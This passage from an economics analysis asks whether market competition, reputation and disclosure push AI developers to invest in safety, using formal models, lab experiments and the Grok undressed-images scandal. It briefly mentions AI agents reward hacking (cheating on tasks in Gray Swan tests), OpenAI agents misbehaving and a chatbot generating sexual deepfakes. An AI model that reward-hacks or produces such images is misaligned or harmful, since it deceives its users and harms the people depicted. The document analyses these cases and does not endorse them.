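The theory applies only if buyers differ in how much they value safety. That is plausible for harms to the buyer, since a bank that lets a model move customers' money has more to lose from a mistake than a student drafting an essay. Jailbreak robustness fits the theory less well, since some buyers may avoid more robust models because of over-refusal. *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) contrasts vertical differentiation with horizontal differentiation, where tastes differ about which product is better. Buyers who are tired of refusals would choose the less strict model without a discount, so a gap in robustness could last even if both models cost the same.

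The theory also assumes that buyers can choose safety separately from capability, but nobody can buy Claude's safeguards with Grok's abilities, or the reverse. When safety and capability are sold together, two firms that differ enough in capability can be equally safe without starting a price war, so they don't have to differ in safety as the theory predicts.

To see what might replace it, suppose quality in the worked example is the sum of capability and safety. The leader scores 0.8 on capability and 0.2 on safety, the most any firm can score. The rival still wants a total of 4/7, or about 0.57, and its capability is already fixed.

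| Rival's capability | Safety it adds | Safety gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |

The weakest rival adds all the safety it can, because it is still well short of 0.57. The most capable rival adds none, because more safety would only bring it closer to the leader. In this example, a developer that catches up in capability has less reason to catch up in safety. This result depends on the same buyers being keen on both capability and safety. Barigozzi and Ma (2018) allow products to have any number of qualities and buyers' tastes for each to vary independently. The qualities that firms choose depend on the marginal buyer's taste, as in Spence, and on how each quality affects the rival's price. Firms differ in quality only under certain conditions, so they may not differ in safety.

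How fiercely AI developers compete on price probably varies by customer. App builders can switch easily and will notice a small price cut, but a company that has trained its staff on one product may not switch to save a little money. A developer short of computing capacity also gains little by undercutting a rival, because it could not serve the rival's customers. Where price competition is weaker, firms with equal safety lose less profit to it, so the model predicts a smaller safety gap.

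The order of decisions may be where the model fits AI development least well. The rival in the model stays behind only because its quality is already fixed when the firms set prices. If it could improve its product as quickly as it could change its price, it would always be tempted to, because a better product wins more customers at any given price. With costless quality, both firms would end up offering the highest quality. Developers can adjust the filters around an AI model within days, as xAI and Anthropic have done, but training a model to resist attacks takes much longer. If buyers could see both and valued them, the theory would predict that filters would converge, because they are cheap and quick to adjust, while a gap would last in the safety that takes months to build.

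## When buyers cannot judge safety

A developer can charge extra for a safer model only if some buyers can tell that it is safer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show that good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and half are bad, or "lemons". A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $4,000 or less.

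Darby and Karni asked how much fraud a free market produces when buyers may never learn they were cheated, unlike the buyer of a lemon, who soon finds out. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's summary of their account, a mechanic with time to spare is tempted to do unnecessary repairs, while one with too much work is tempted to charge for repairs he hasn't done.

An AI developer decides how safe to make its model, whereas the owner of a used car has to sell it as it is. The danger that nobody pays to build safe models is therefore greater than the danger that safe models leave the market.

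### When credence markets work

Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out when sellers of credence goods have a reason to be honest. In their model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. An expert diagnoses the problem and can then cheat in three ways. Undertreatment is a cheap repair that doesn't fix the problem. Overtreatment is an expensive repair when a cheap one would do. Overcharging is billing for an expensive repair after doing a cheap one.

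They prove that experts treat everyone correctly if three conditions hold.

| Condition | Meaning | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar buyers | All buyers are equally likely to have the major problem, and a repair is worth the same to each | A seller with market power gives honest advice only to some customers |
| Commitment to one expert | Whoever makes the diagnosis also does the repair | Customers pay for several diagnoses, or sellers overcharge |
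| Liability or verifiability | The seller has to fix the problem, or the buyer can prove which repair the seller did | Sellers do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one |

Verifiability works differently from liability. Suppose a minor repair costs the garage 2 and a major one costs 6. If customers can verify which repair they got, the garage can charge 5 for the minor repair and 9 for the major one. It then earns 3 either way and has no reason to lie about which repair the car needs. Customers can work this out from the price list, so they trust a garage with equal mark-ups and avoid one that earns more on major repairs.

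A garage that is liable for its work has to get the car running, but customers can't check what it did. They therefore expect to pay the higher of the two prices whatever is wrong, so garages end up charging one price for everything. With a single price, a garage does the cheapest repair that works, which is also the efficient one.

If neither condition holds, every expert does the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so they buy only if a cheap repair is worth the risk that it won't fix the problem. If it isn't, the market disappears. A monopolist would charge as much as customers will pay for a repair that might not work, while competing experts would bid the price down to the cost of the cheap repair without improving its quality.

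### Competition and liability in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 students, who played buyers and sellers for real money. Each market had four buyers and four sellers and ran for 16 rounds. In every round, a buyer had a 50% chance of needing high quality. Sufficient quality was worth 10 points to the buyer, and insufficient quality nothing. Low quality cost the seller 2 points to supply, and high quality cost 6. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

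The experiment had 16 versions, one for each combination of liability, verifiability, competition and the chance to recognise a seller from earlier rounds. In versions without competition, a computer paired each buyer with one seller. In versions with competition, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them. The table shows the four versions in which buyers could neither verify quality nor recognise sellers.

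| | Neither | Competition only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 73% | 82% | 99% |
| Undertreatment of buyers who needed high quality | 53% | 73% | impossible | impossible |
| Average price paid | 7.08 | 5.35 | 7.77 | 5.42 |
| Share of possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 13% | 84% | 92% |
| Average buyer's earnings | 1.00 | 1.21 | 2.12 | 4.56 |

Without liability, competition cut the price by about a quarter and drew in many more buyers, but quality did not improve. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, although the increase was not statistically significant. Buyers earned 1.21 points on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received for staying out. Liability raised the gains from trade from 18% of the maximum to 84%.

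The prices help explain why competition did so little for quality. When buyers could choose among sellers, the average posted price for high quality in completed sales was 5.73 points. High quality cost 6 points to supply, so a seller who charged the average price lost money by supplying it to a buyer who needed it. Without competition, the average posted price was 7.28 points, which left an honest seller some profit.

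Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model predicts that verifiability will work as well as liability, but verifiability alone left the gains from trade at 16% and undertreatment at 60%. Sellers set equal mark-ups, which the theory relies on, only about 4% of the time. Adding competition to verifiability significantly raised the gains from trade, to 34%, but they remained far below the level achieved with liability.

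Competition had worked much better in an earlier experiment by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which buyers always found out when a seller had cheated them. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that a good reputation is worth less when cheating can go unnoticed. In the versions of their own experiment without liability, letting buyers recognise sellers did not significantly reduce undertreatment.

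Sellers with identical incentives also behaved very differently. With no safeguards, 27% of sellers supplied the right quality in every round, and 27% (13 of 48) always supplied low quality. Some of the spread in quality therefore came from the sellers' own scruples. If AI companies differ in a similar way, some of the safety differences between them may have little to do with the market.

### Why an AI developer is not a mechanic

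Undertreatment has a close counterpart in AI safety, since a developer can sell a model that is less safe than its customers need. Overtreatment and overcharging do not, because a mechanic examines each car and decides what to do with it, while an AI developer trains a model once and sells it to everyone.

Equal mark-ups would not solve the problem for AI. They work for a garage because it bears the extra cost of a major repair only when it does one, and it can cover that cost in the price of the repair. Much of the cost of AI safety is fixed, so a developer can recover it only if enough customers pay more for the safer model or choose it over a rival's.

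Buyers can judge AI safety more easily than car repair in one respect. An honest repair on one car is little evidence of how the next will be done, but a developer's customers mostly use the same few models. A good outside test, such as FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks, can therefore inform all of them at once, at least until the developer changes its filters.

Liability in the laboratory was also stronger than any court could make it, because the software prevented sellers from supplying too little quality. That makes the rule closer to a minimum quality standard than to the threat of a lawsuit. Real liability law would therefore probably produce a smaller increase than the one from 18% to 84%.

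### Two developers and a hidden quality

Zhang and colleagues' two-developer model suits AI better because each firm makes one product for all its customers. The firms decide whether to invest in reliability, then set prices. In the full version, a firm that invests can also pay for certification, which helps more buyers understand how reliable its product is. Holding the share of buyers who understand the evidence fixed makes the model simpler and its predictions about competition easier to see.

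A share L of buyers understand the safety evidence. Using the safer model is worth v to a buyer, but only buyers who understand the evidence take v into account when they choose. All buyers notice the safer model's inconveniences, such as slower answers or over-refusal, which lower its value to them by i. The safer model also costs c more per customer to serve. Averaged over all buyers, the safer model's perceived advantage, net of this extra cost, is d = Lv − i − c.

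Investing also has a fixed cost, F. All amounts are per buyer in the whole market, so F is the total fixed cost divided by the number of buyers.

Buyers also prefer some developers for reasons unrelated to safety. Some have already connected one developer's model to their software, and others like the way it writes. The symbol t stands for the smallest discount that would persuade a firm's most attached customer to switch to an otherwise equal rival. When t is small, customers switch easily and competition is intense.

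If both developers make the same choice, they split the market equally. Each charges t above its unit cost and earns t/2, minus F if it has invested.

If only one invests, let p be its price and q its rival's. Its share of buyers is 1/2 + (Lv − i − p + q)/(2t). Each firm picks the price that earns it the most given the other's price, which leads to p = c + t + d/3 and q = t − d/3. The safer firm then has a share of 1/2 + d/(6t). Multiplying each firm's share by its profit per customer gives the total profits:

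- safer firm: (3t + d)²/(18t) − F
- cheaper firm: (3t − d)²/(18t)

These formulas apply when d is between 0 and 3t. Above 3t, the safer firm takes the whole market.

The decision to invest comes down to two comparisons. If neither firm has invested, a firm that invests alone raises its profit from t/2 to (3t + d)²/(18t) − F. This is worthwhile if F is below d/3 + d²/(18t). If both have invested, a firm that drops out goes from t/2 − F to (3t − d)²/(18t). It stays in if F is below d/3 − d²/(18t). There are therefore three possible outcomes:

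- Both invest if F is below d/3 − d²/(18t).
- Neither invests if F is above d/3 + d²/(18t).
- One invests and the other does not if F is in between.

The first firm to invest gains more than the second because its profit per customer and its number of customers both rise, and total profit is the product of the two. The second firm only wins back what it lost to the first, starting from low sales and a low profit per customer.

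For example, let v = 2, i = 0.1, c = 0.2 and L = 0.5, so that d = 0.7. With t = 1, the firms would do as follows.

| | Price | Share of buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, if neither invests | 1.00 | 50% | 0.500 |
| Safer firm in a split | 1.43 | 62% | 0.761 − F |
| Cheaper firm in a split | 0.77 | 38% | 0.294 |
| Each firm, if both invest | 1.20 | 50% | 0.500 − F |

Before subtracting the fixed cost F, a firm that invests alone adds 0.261 to its profit, and a firm that invests after its rival has done so adds 0.206. If F is between 0.206 and 0.261, therefore, one firm invests and the other does not.

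### What tougher competition does

At t = 0.5, customers switch twice as easily, and the market splits if F is between 0.179 and 0.288. This range is d²/(9t) wide, so halving t doubles its width, but its midpoint is always d/3. More intense competition therefore makes a split more likely without making investment more or less attractive overall.

| Fixed cost per buyer, F | t = 1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.25 |
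|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | both invest | both invest | one invests |
| 0.19 | both invest | one invests | one invests |
| 0.23 | one invests | one invests | one invests |
| 0.27 | neither invests | one invests | one invests |
| 0.32 | neither invests | neither invests | one invests |

More intense competition can raise or lower the safety level, depending on the fixed cost, F. At F = 0.19, intensifying competition from t = 1 to t = 0.5 causes one of two safe developers to stop investing, and the share of buyers with a safe model falls from 100% to 73%. At F = 0.27, the same change causes one of two unsafe developers to start investing, and the share rises from zero to 73%. The spread between the two developers widens in both cases.

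In the first case, attackers gain a poorly protected model that they didn't have before. In the second, buyers gain, but an attacker's targets may not, because the attacker can still use the model from the developer that did not invest. So if safety depends mostly on the least protected model, more intense competition in this example can do harm but little good.

Growth in the number of buyers has a different effect because it spreads the fixed cost over more people. If the amounts are in dollars and the investment costs $100 million, neither firm invests at t = 1 until the market reaches about 384 million buyers. One firm then invests, which opens a safety gap, and the other closes it by investing at about 485 million. At t = 0.5, the first firm invests sooner, at about 347 million buyers, but the second waits until about 559 million. Growth closes the gap only if the cost of making a model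 safe doesn't grow just as fast, and that cost may well grow as models become more capable.

### How many buyers need to understand

Investment pays only if d is positive, so the share of buyers who understand the evidence must exceed (i + c)/v, a threshold of 15% in the example.

| Share who understand, L | Perceived advantage, d | Split if F is between (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1 | neither invests at any F |
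| 30% | 0.3 | 0.095 and 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.206 and 0.261 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 0.339 and 0.527 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 0.406 and 0.727 |

At 10%, the firms would not invest even if the fixed cost were zero. Buyers would on average see a benefit of only 0.2 from the safer model, less than the 0.3 it would add in inconvenience and extra running costs, even though its actual benefit to each user would be 2.

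When buyers understand safety better, both thresholds rise, so the number of firms that invest never falls. The range in which only one firm invests also widens. Teaching buyers about safety could therefore raise overall safety but widen the gap between the two developers, if it persuades only one of them to invest.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a "quality trap", in which neither firm invests although society would be better off if one did. With L = 0.5 and t = 1, this happens whenever F is between 0.261 and about 1.03. They blame the trap on buyers' limited understanding, but that is only part of the cause in this example. Even if every buyer understood the evidence, neither firm would invest when F is between 0.727 and about 1.25, although one safer model would still be worth its cost. The safer firm has to give customers some of the benefit to win them from its rival, so its profit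 is less than the investment is worth to society.

With L fixed, low pooling and high pooling cannot both be stable in the same market. In the full version of the model they can, because a firm that invests alone has to pay for certification to stand out. If both firms invest, neither needs to certify, since their AI models are equally good. An expensive certificate can therefore deter a firm from investing alone, even though both firms would keep investing if they were already doing so.

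### How far to trust the model

The formulas treat every buyer as seeing the average advantage of the safer model, but when L = 0.5, half the buyers see a benefit of 2 and the other half see none. This makes no difference if competition is mild, and with the numbers above the formulas are exact at t = 1.5. When competition is more intense, the two groups start to go to different firms, and the formulas are only a rough guide.

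If the two groups of buyers are modeled separately at t = 1, the safer firm sells to every buyer who understands the evidence and to about 12% of the rest. It earns 1.247 before the fixed cost F, and its rival earns 0.780. Both earn more than the 0.5 they would each earn by selling identical models, because firms with different customers have less reason to cut prices. One firm therefore invests in safety at any F up to 0.747. The other never does, even if safety is free, because matching its rival would lower its earnings to 0.5. The same incentive to stay behind exists in markets where every buyer can see quality. Averaging the two groups therefore understates how strongly the market tends to split.

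It also hides the possibility of a niche market. When only 10% of buyers understand the evidence, the two-group version still predicts no investment at t = 1. At t = 0.1, however, firms selling identical models earn only 0.05 each. A safer firm could charge the informed 10% a high price, give up the other 90%, and earn at least 0.16 before its fixed cost. Strong competition over ordinary models can therefore make it worthwhile to build a safer, more expensive model for a small group of buyers, even when d is negative.

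The model has only two levels of quality, so it can predict whether there will be a gap between developers but not how wide. It also starts with two identical firms, so it can't predict which will invest. The behavior of the laboratory sellers suggests that the more scrupulous firm invests first.

More than two developers sell AI models, and extra firms could change the result. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) studies any number of sellers who all charge the same fixed price. Each buyer gets a noisy signal of each product's quality, perhaps from a short trial. In the best equilibrium for buyers, each buyer chooses the product with the best signal, provided that signal is good enough.

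A seller that skimps on quality is less likely to have the best quality signal when it has many rivals. If signals are informative enough, adding sellers therefore raises either quality or the chance that buyers trust a seller enough to buy. Nobody buys if signals are too noisy, however many sellers there are. People would probably still buy AI models for their abilities, so the nearest equivalent of that outcome for AI is a market where models sell but no developer invests in safety.

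In Wolitzky's model, every seller that makes a sale offers the same quality, because nobody would knowingly buy a worse product at the same price. A less safe developer needs to offer something in return, such as a lower price or fewer refusals.

Wolitzky assumes that higher quality raises the cost of each sale but adds no fixed cost. When quality does have fixed costs, extra sellers discourage investment, as in Vives's analysis, and quality eventually falls towards zero as the number of sellers grows. Since much of the cost of AI safety is fixed, adding more and more developers is probably not a good way to improve safety.

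Zhang and colleagues also assume that every buyer buys from one of the two firms, so safer models never bring new customers into the market. If both firms invest, they keep the same customers and each earns F less. At F = 0.15 and t = 1, for example, each earns 0.35 instead of 0.5. Each invests only because it would otherwise lose business to the other, so both would gain by agreeing not to compete on safety. If safer models attracted people who would otherwise avoid AI, firms would keep more of the benefit, and both would invest at somewhat higher fixed costs.

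Finally, the model has a single period, which leaves out repeat purchases and any fear of losing a good name.

### When the buyer does not benefit

Reward hacking fits the model fairly well, since v is positive for the customer but few customers can compare how often rival agents cheat. The model predicts that some developers will invest in preventing reward hacking and others won't. The large gap between OpenAI's and xAI's models in Gray Swan's tests is consistent with that, but xAI may have tried to prevent cheating and failed.

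Jailbreak robustness is a harder case, because the buyer's own benefit, v, may be close to zero. If v is zero, then d = −i − c, which is negative (−0.3 with the example's costs) however many buyers understand the evidence. Selling to a niche of well-informed customers doesn't help either, because even they would see only a model that refuses more often and costs more to run. Under these assumptions, neither firm invests, whatever the fixed cost or the intensity of competition.

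Some customers, such as retailers with public chatbots, benefit from robustness. For d to be positive, the benefit to each buyer would have to exceed 0.6 if half of buyers understood the evidence, and 3 if only a tenth did.

Developers can also make d less negative by reducing i and c. This gives them a commercial reason to make safeguards cheaper to run or less annoying, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's biology filter. But if buyers get nothing from robustness, removing the safeguard is even cheaper.

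Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless spend enough on robustness that their models withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Demand from customers who choose a model for their own benefit can't explain that spending, so the companies must have another reason for it.

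## Reputation as a reason to stay safe

Another possible reason is fear of getting caught. A developer that quietly weakens its safeguards saves money now but may lose business for years if the public finds out. Whether this fear deters a developer depends on how much it earns from its reputation.

### The profit that keeps a firm honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider a market where every customer hears at once about any firm that cheats on quality, and never buys from it again. Even so, firms cheat if competition has driven the price of a high-quality product down to its cost. An honest firm then makes no profit on future sales, so it has no reason to give up the one-period profit from cheating to keep its customers. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality. Firms supply high quality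 only if the price stays far enough above cost that the profit they would lose on future sales outweighs the gain from cheating.

A firm's reputation rent is the future profit it loses if customers catch it cutting quality. The loss in each period is π, the difference between what the firm earns with a good reputation and without one. The firm saves g per period by cutting safety, and customers find out with probability q. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar received next period, so a patient firm has a δ close to 1.

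Losing π in every later period costs the firm δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). A firm that cuts safety for one period gains g and runs a risk q of that loss. It therefore stays honest if qδπ/(1 − δ) is at least g, or equivalently if

π ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δq).

The same condition applies to a firm that would keep cutting safety until someone noticed, if it then lost all its profit. With g = 1, the firm needs the following rent per period.

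| Chance that customers find out, q | Impatient firm (δ = 0.8) | δ = 0.9 | Patient firm (δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 2.50 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 2% | 12.50 | 5.56 | 2.63 |

When δ is 0.9 and customers have a 50% chance of finding out, a rent of less than a quarter of the saving is enough. If the chance is 2%, the rent has to be more than five times the saving. Jailbreak robustness is probably near the bottom of the table unless outsiders test for it.

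Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the same condition in different notation and gives safety features as an example of quality that buyers may fail to notice even after purchase. In his model, a new firm has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until it has built a reputation, and the premium it earns later only makes up for that early loss. Firms with different reputations coexist, and the premium is larger for higher quality because a firm with a better product would save more by cutting quality. When quality is harder to detect, the premium rises and buyers settle for lower quality. A minimum quality standard reduces the premium because it limits how far a firm can cut quality.

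Klein and Leffler add that the premium has to be higher if customers forget about the cheating or if new customers who never heard about it keep arriving. Both seem likely in a market growing as fast as AI. But customers who pay by the month can leave soon after bad news, which strengthens the threat of losing them.

### Competition shrinks the rent but gives customers somewhere to go

Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that competition can eliminate the price premium that keeps firms from cutting quality. Suppose every firm charges just enough to make high quality worth supplying, and one of them temporarily lowers its price. Buyers can reasonably trust that its quality hasn't fallen, because cutting quality would save the firm the same amount whatever it charges today, and it would still lose the profit it expects on later sales. The firm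 therefore gains customers. But its rivals have the same reason to lower their prices, so the premium cannot last, and without it no firm has a reason to supply high quality.

The argument works only if the firm keeps enough of the customers it wins. If they would soon leave, the firm would profit more by cheating them before they left, so buyers wouldn't trust the discount. Price wars may therefore threaten hidden quality most where a discount wins lasting business, for example from a company choosing which model to build into its software. Kranton suggests that trade associations that limit competition could protect quality, although customers would pay higher prices.

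The case for competition starts from a problem with monopoly. A monopolist that always behaves well eventually convinces its customers that it is a good firm. They then blame any bad experience on luck, so the monopolist can stop making an effort without losing their trust. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner 2002) shows how rivals can prevent this. If other firms have spotless records, a customer has no reason to stay with one that has just disappointed, however good its history. The threat of losing customers keeps firms working hard, though it also ruins some good firms that were merely unlucky.

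Competition lowers π in Kranton's model, where price cutting reduces what a firm earns with a good name, but raises it in Hörner's, where rivals reduce what a firm earns without one. However, Hörner's customers leave because they notice a bad outcome. Customers may well notice when their AI agent deletes the wrong files, but they won't notice when the model they use helps a stranger build a weapon, unless the news gets out.

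*Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) combines the two effects in a model where one firm can cheat and its rivals always supply high quality. Customers learn the true quality after each purchase, so q is 1. In the example below, δ is 0.51, and the amounts are calculated from Bar-Isaac's formulas and multiplied by 10,000 to make them readable.

| Number of rivals | Profit per period with a good name | Profit per period without it | Value today of the profit lost by cheating | Immediate gain from cheating | Outcome |
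|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491.7 | 468.6 | 24.1 | 25.4 | cheats |
| 10 | 62.7 | 53.4 | 9.7 | 9.3 | stays honest |
| 50 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | cheats |

With one rival, a disgraced firm keeps 95% of its profit, so the threat of disgrace does little to deter cheating. With 50 rivals it keeps less than half, but it has little profit to lose. The gain from cheating, g, also falls as rivals take customers, because cheating saves money on each sale and the firm makes fewer sales. In this example the firm stays honest if it has between three and about two dozen rivals.

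Bar-Isaac chose the numbers to show that the effect can change direction, and the margins are thin, so we can't infer from the numbers how many AI developers would be best. More generally in the model, honesty fails once there are enough rivals. Making products closer substitutes has no consistent effect either. In another of Bar-Isaac's examples, the firm is honest when products are unrelated. As they become more alike, it cheats, then is honest again, and finally cheats. The economist Paolo Vanin finds a clearer pattern in a different model. Closer substitutes tend to go with lower initial quality and less trusting customers, while the number of competitors has no clear relationship with quality.

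### Which firms cut safety first

Some developers have more to lose than others. Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each save 1 per period by cutting safety, with a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a 10% chance per period that customers find out. Each then needs a rent of at least 1.11 per period to stay honest.

| | Alder's rent | Birch's rent | Cedar's rent | Who stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
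| At the start | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | all three |
| Competition halves the rents | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Alder |
| Competition halves them again | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | nobody |

The safety level falls at each step, while the spread widens and then closes. Better detection can make up for thinner margins. If customers had a 50% chance of finding out, the rent needed would be only 0.22, and all three would stay safe even in the last row.

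Differences in patience have a similar effect. If two developers each earn a rent of 1 and customers have a 10% chance of finding out about cheating, a developer with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 stays honest and one with a δ of 0.8 doesn't. A developer that might run out of money next year has good reason to act like the less patient one.

The gap can also reinforce itself. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that high-quality firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied, even if buyers judge quality imperfectly. More customers usually mean more profit to protect, but also more money saved by cheating on quality. A firm that has already lost its reputation has little left to protect, and so little reason to improve unless customers are willing to forgive it.

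### When one firm's accident discredits all

So far we have assumed that customers blame only the firm that cheated. Klein and Leffler point out that if customers can't tell firms' products apart, one firm's bad quality reduces the whole industry's future sales. If four equal firms shared the loss that would otherwise fall on the cheater alone, each would need four times the rent to stay honest.

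AI customers usually know whose model they are using, so they can blame the right company. But a bad enough accident might put people off AI, or lead a government to restrict every developer. Suppose that in each period there is a 10% chance that an accident at another developer wipes out every developer's rents. A careful developer then has less future rent to protect, as if its δ had fallen from 0.9 to 0.81. The rent it needs roughly doubles, from 0.22 to 0.47 if its own customers have a 50% chance of catching it, and from 5.6 to 11.7 if they have a 2% chance. A careful developer also can't count on winning a disgraced rival's customers, because they may give up on AI instead.

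Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explains how a group's bad reputation can persist. When people see only part of a person's record, they also judge that person by how the group has behaved. If they distrust the whole group, an honest member gains little from honesty, so members cheat and the distrust turns out to be justified. In Tirole's example, a single bad period can have permanent effects. Members who cheated no longer have a good reputation to protect, and newcomers, who are distrusted because of them, start cheating too. One period of good behavior isn't enough to undo the damage. A shared reputation can therefore narrow safety differences between developers by making all of them less safe.

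Sharing a reputation can also encourage effort. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) compares two firms that sell under one brand with two that sell under their own names. Firms that share a brand are tempted to rely on each other's efforts. But a firm with an excellent reputation of its own may stop trying, because one bad result will hardly hurt it. A shared reputation never becomes that secure, so each firm has to keep working to maintain it. If firms are impatient enough, the shared brand gives them a stronger incentive to make an effort than separate brands would.

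### Whether customers left after AI incidents

In all these models, customers punish a firm once they learn what it has done. Grok provides a test because its failure in January 2026 was widely publicized. Users of the social network X had been asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. Some of the images showed minors, and governments in several parts of the world objected.

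Customers did not leave in large numbers. Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to figures from research firm Apptopia in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Sherwood News reported that Grok climbed from 44th to 4th place in Apple's US app rankings after Christmas. Kantrowitz (2026) noted in the newsletter *Big Technology* that downloads surged just as the news broke.

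This doesn't prove that the scandal attracted people, because Grok was already growing fast. Its share had been 1.9% a year earlier and had risen by an average of 1.1 percentage points a month before jumping by 3.8 points in January. In relative terms, though, January's growth of 27% was not far above the earlier average of about 20% a month. The figures also show only the net change in users, so some may have left in disgust while more arrived.

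Some of the new users probably wanted what the critics objected to. By June, sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic, according to a report covered in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026). xAI responded early on by limiting image generation on X to paying users, while leaving the separate app and website largely as they were. This gave people who wanted such images on X a reason to subscribe.

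In terms of the condition, q was close to 1, but π seems to have been small or even negative among consumers. Better detection doesn't help if customers don't mind what it reveals. The people harmed were mostly the women and children in the pictures, who had no subscription to cancel. They could turn instead to courts and regulators, which posed a larger financial threat. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public. The article also reported that dozens of sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's website in June, despite the restrictions xAI had announced in January.

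Rivals didn't gain market share from the scandal. Grok's share rose, and the others together lost 3.8 percentage points. There is also little sign that the scandal put people off chatbots in general. Web traffic figures in Fortune (2026) show that Google's Gemini passed two billion monthly visits for the first time in January, and that ChatGPT's traffic recovered after two months of decline.

The app figures are weak evidence about companies that buy AI, because those companies may worry more about being associated with a scandal. A developer known for caution might also have suffered more than xAI did. If people choose Claude partly because they trust Anthropic to be careful, a similar scandal would remove that reason, whereas somebody who chose Grok for its permissiveness would have no such reason to leave. Customers would then punish only the developers known for caution, which would help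 keep the safety gap open. This would also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI spend money on safeguards that most of their customers never notice, but it remains a guess until a developer with a good reputation loses it.

The incidents that OpenAI disclosed later in 2026, in which its agents misbehaved, come closer to such a test because a misbehaving agent can hurt the customer who runs it, which gives customers a selfish reason to react. But ChatGPT was already losing ground to Gemini. In December 2025 its web traffic fell by about 6% while Gemini's rose by 28%, and over the year to January 2026 Gemini's share of the app market grew from 14.7% to 25.2%. A further fall in ChatGPT's share after the disclosures could be a continuation of that trend, so it would be weak evidence that customers were punishing OpenAI.

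## Whether ratings and disclosure close the gap

Customers can reward careful developers or punish careless ones only if they can tell them apart. Developers could help by publishing their own test results, and a well-known argument in economics implies that nearly all of them will, because customers will assume that a developer that publishes nothing has bad results.

### Why silence should look suspicious

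Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that firms will disclose their quality voluntarily if they can prove it for free. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every firm stays silent, buyers pay 50, so any firm above 50 would earn more by proving its quality. Once those firms disclose, buyers realise that the silent ones average only 25, so firms above 25 disclose too. This process, called unraveling, continues until every firm but the worst has disclosed.

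Unraveling reveals the differences in quality between firms but does not necessarily narrow them. A firm whose quality everyone now knows to be 20 will improve only if the higher price it could then charge covers the cost of improving.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, and most of them don't hold for AI developers. One is that disclosure is free. Suppose instead that publishing costs 10, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay the quality they expect. If firms below some quality x stay silent, buyers pay them x/2, so a firm at x gains x/2 by publishing. That firm breaks even when x is 20, so the bottom fifth of firms stay silent.

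Buyers also have to understand the proof. If only half of them do, and the rest pay the same either way, publishing is worth half as much and the bottom two-fifths of firms publish nothing. If only a fifth understand, even the best firm gains no more than the 10 it spends. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) finds that firms may disclose nothing when too few customers would understand. Mandatory disclosure then helps the customers who understand it, makes no difference to the others, and harms the seller.

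Unraveling also fails if firms don't know their own quality. A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people cause harm. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index ran one on the flagship model that the institute assessed. So a developer that publishes no trial result isn't necessarily hiding a bad one. Forcing developers to publish might not help either, because a firm that has to reveal whatever it finds may choose to investigate its own quality less, as Dranove and Jin point out.

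Buyers must also be able to trust what firms publish. According to the institute, almost no AI company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and the institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

### Why rivals may prefer silence

Even if disclosure is free, competing firms may avoid it. *Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) shows that competition can leave only the high-quality firms disclosing. One reason is that proof of similar quality can start a price war. In the earlier example where buyers can see quality, a rival with a quality of 0.95 earned only 0.005 against a leader with a quality of 1. If the rival could hide its quality and buyers took it to be 0.5, it would earn 0.020. Hiding its quality is therefore more profitable for the rival here, provided buyers don't assume the very worst.

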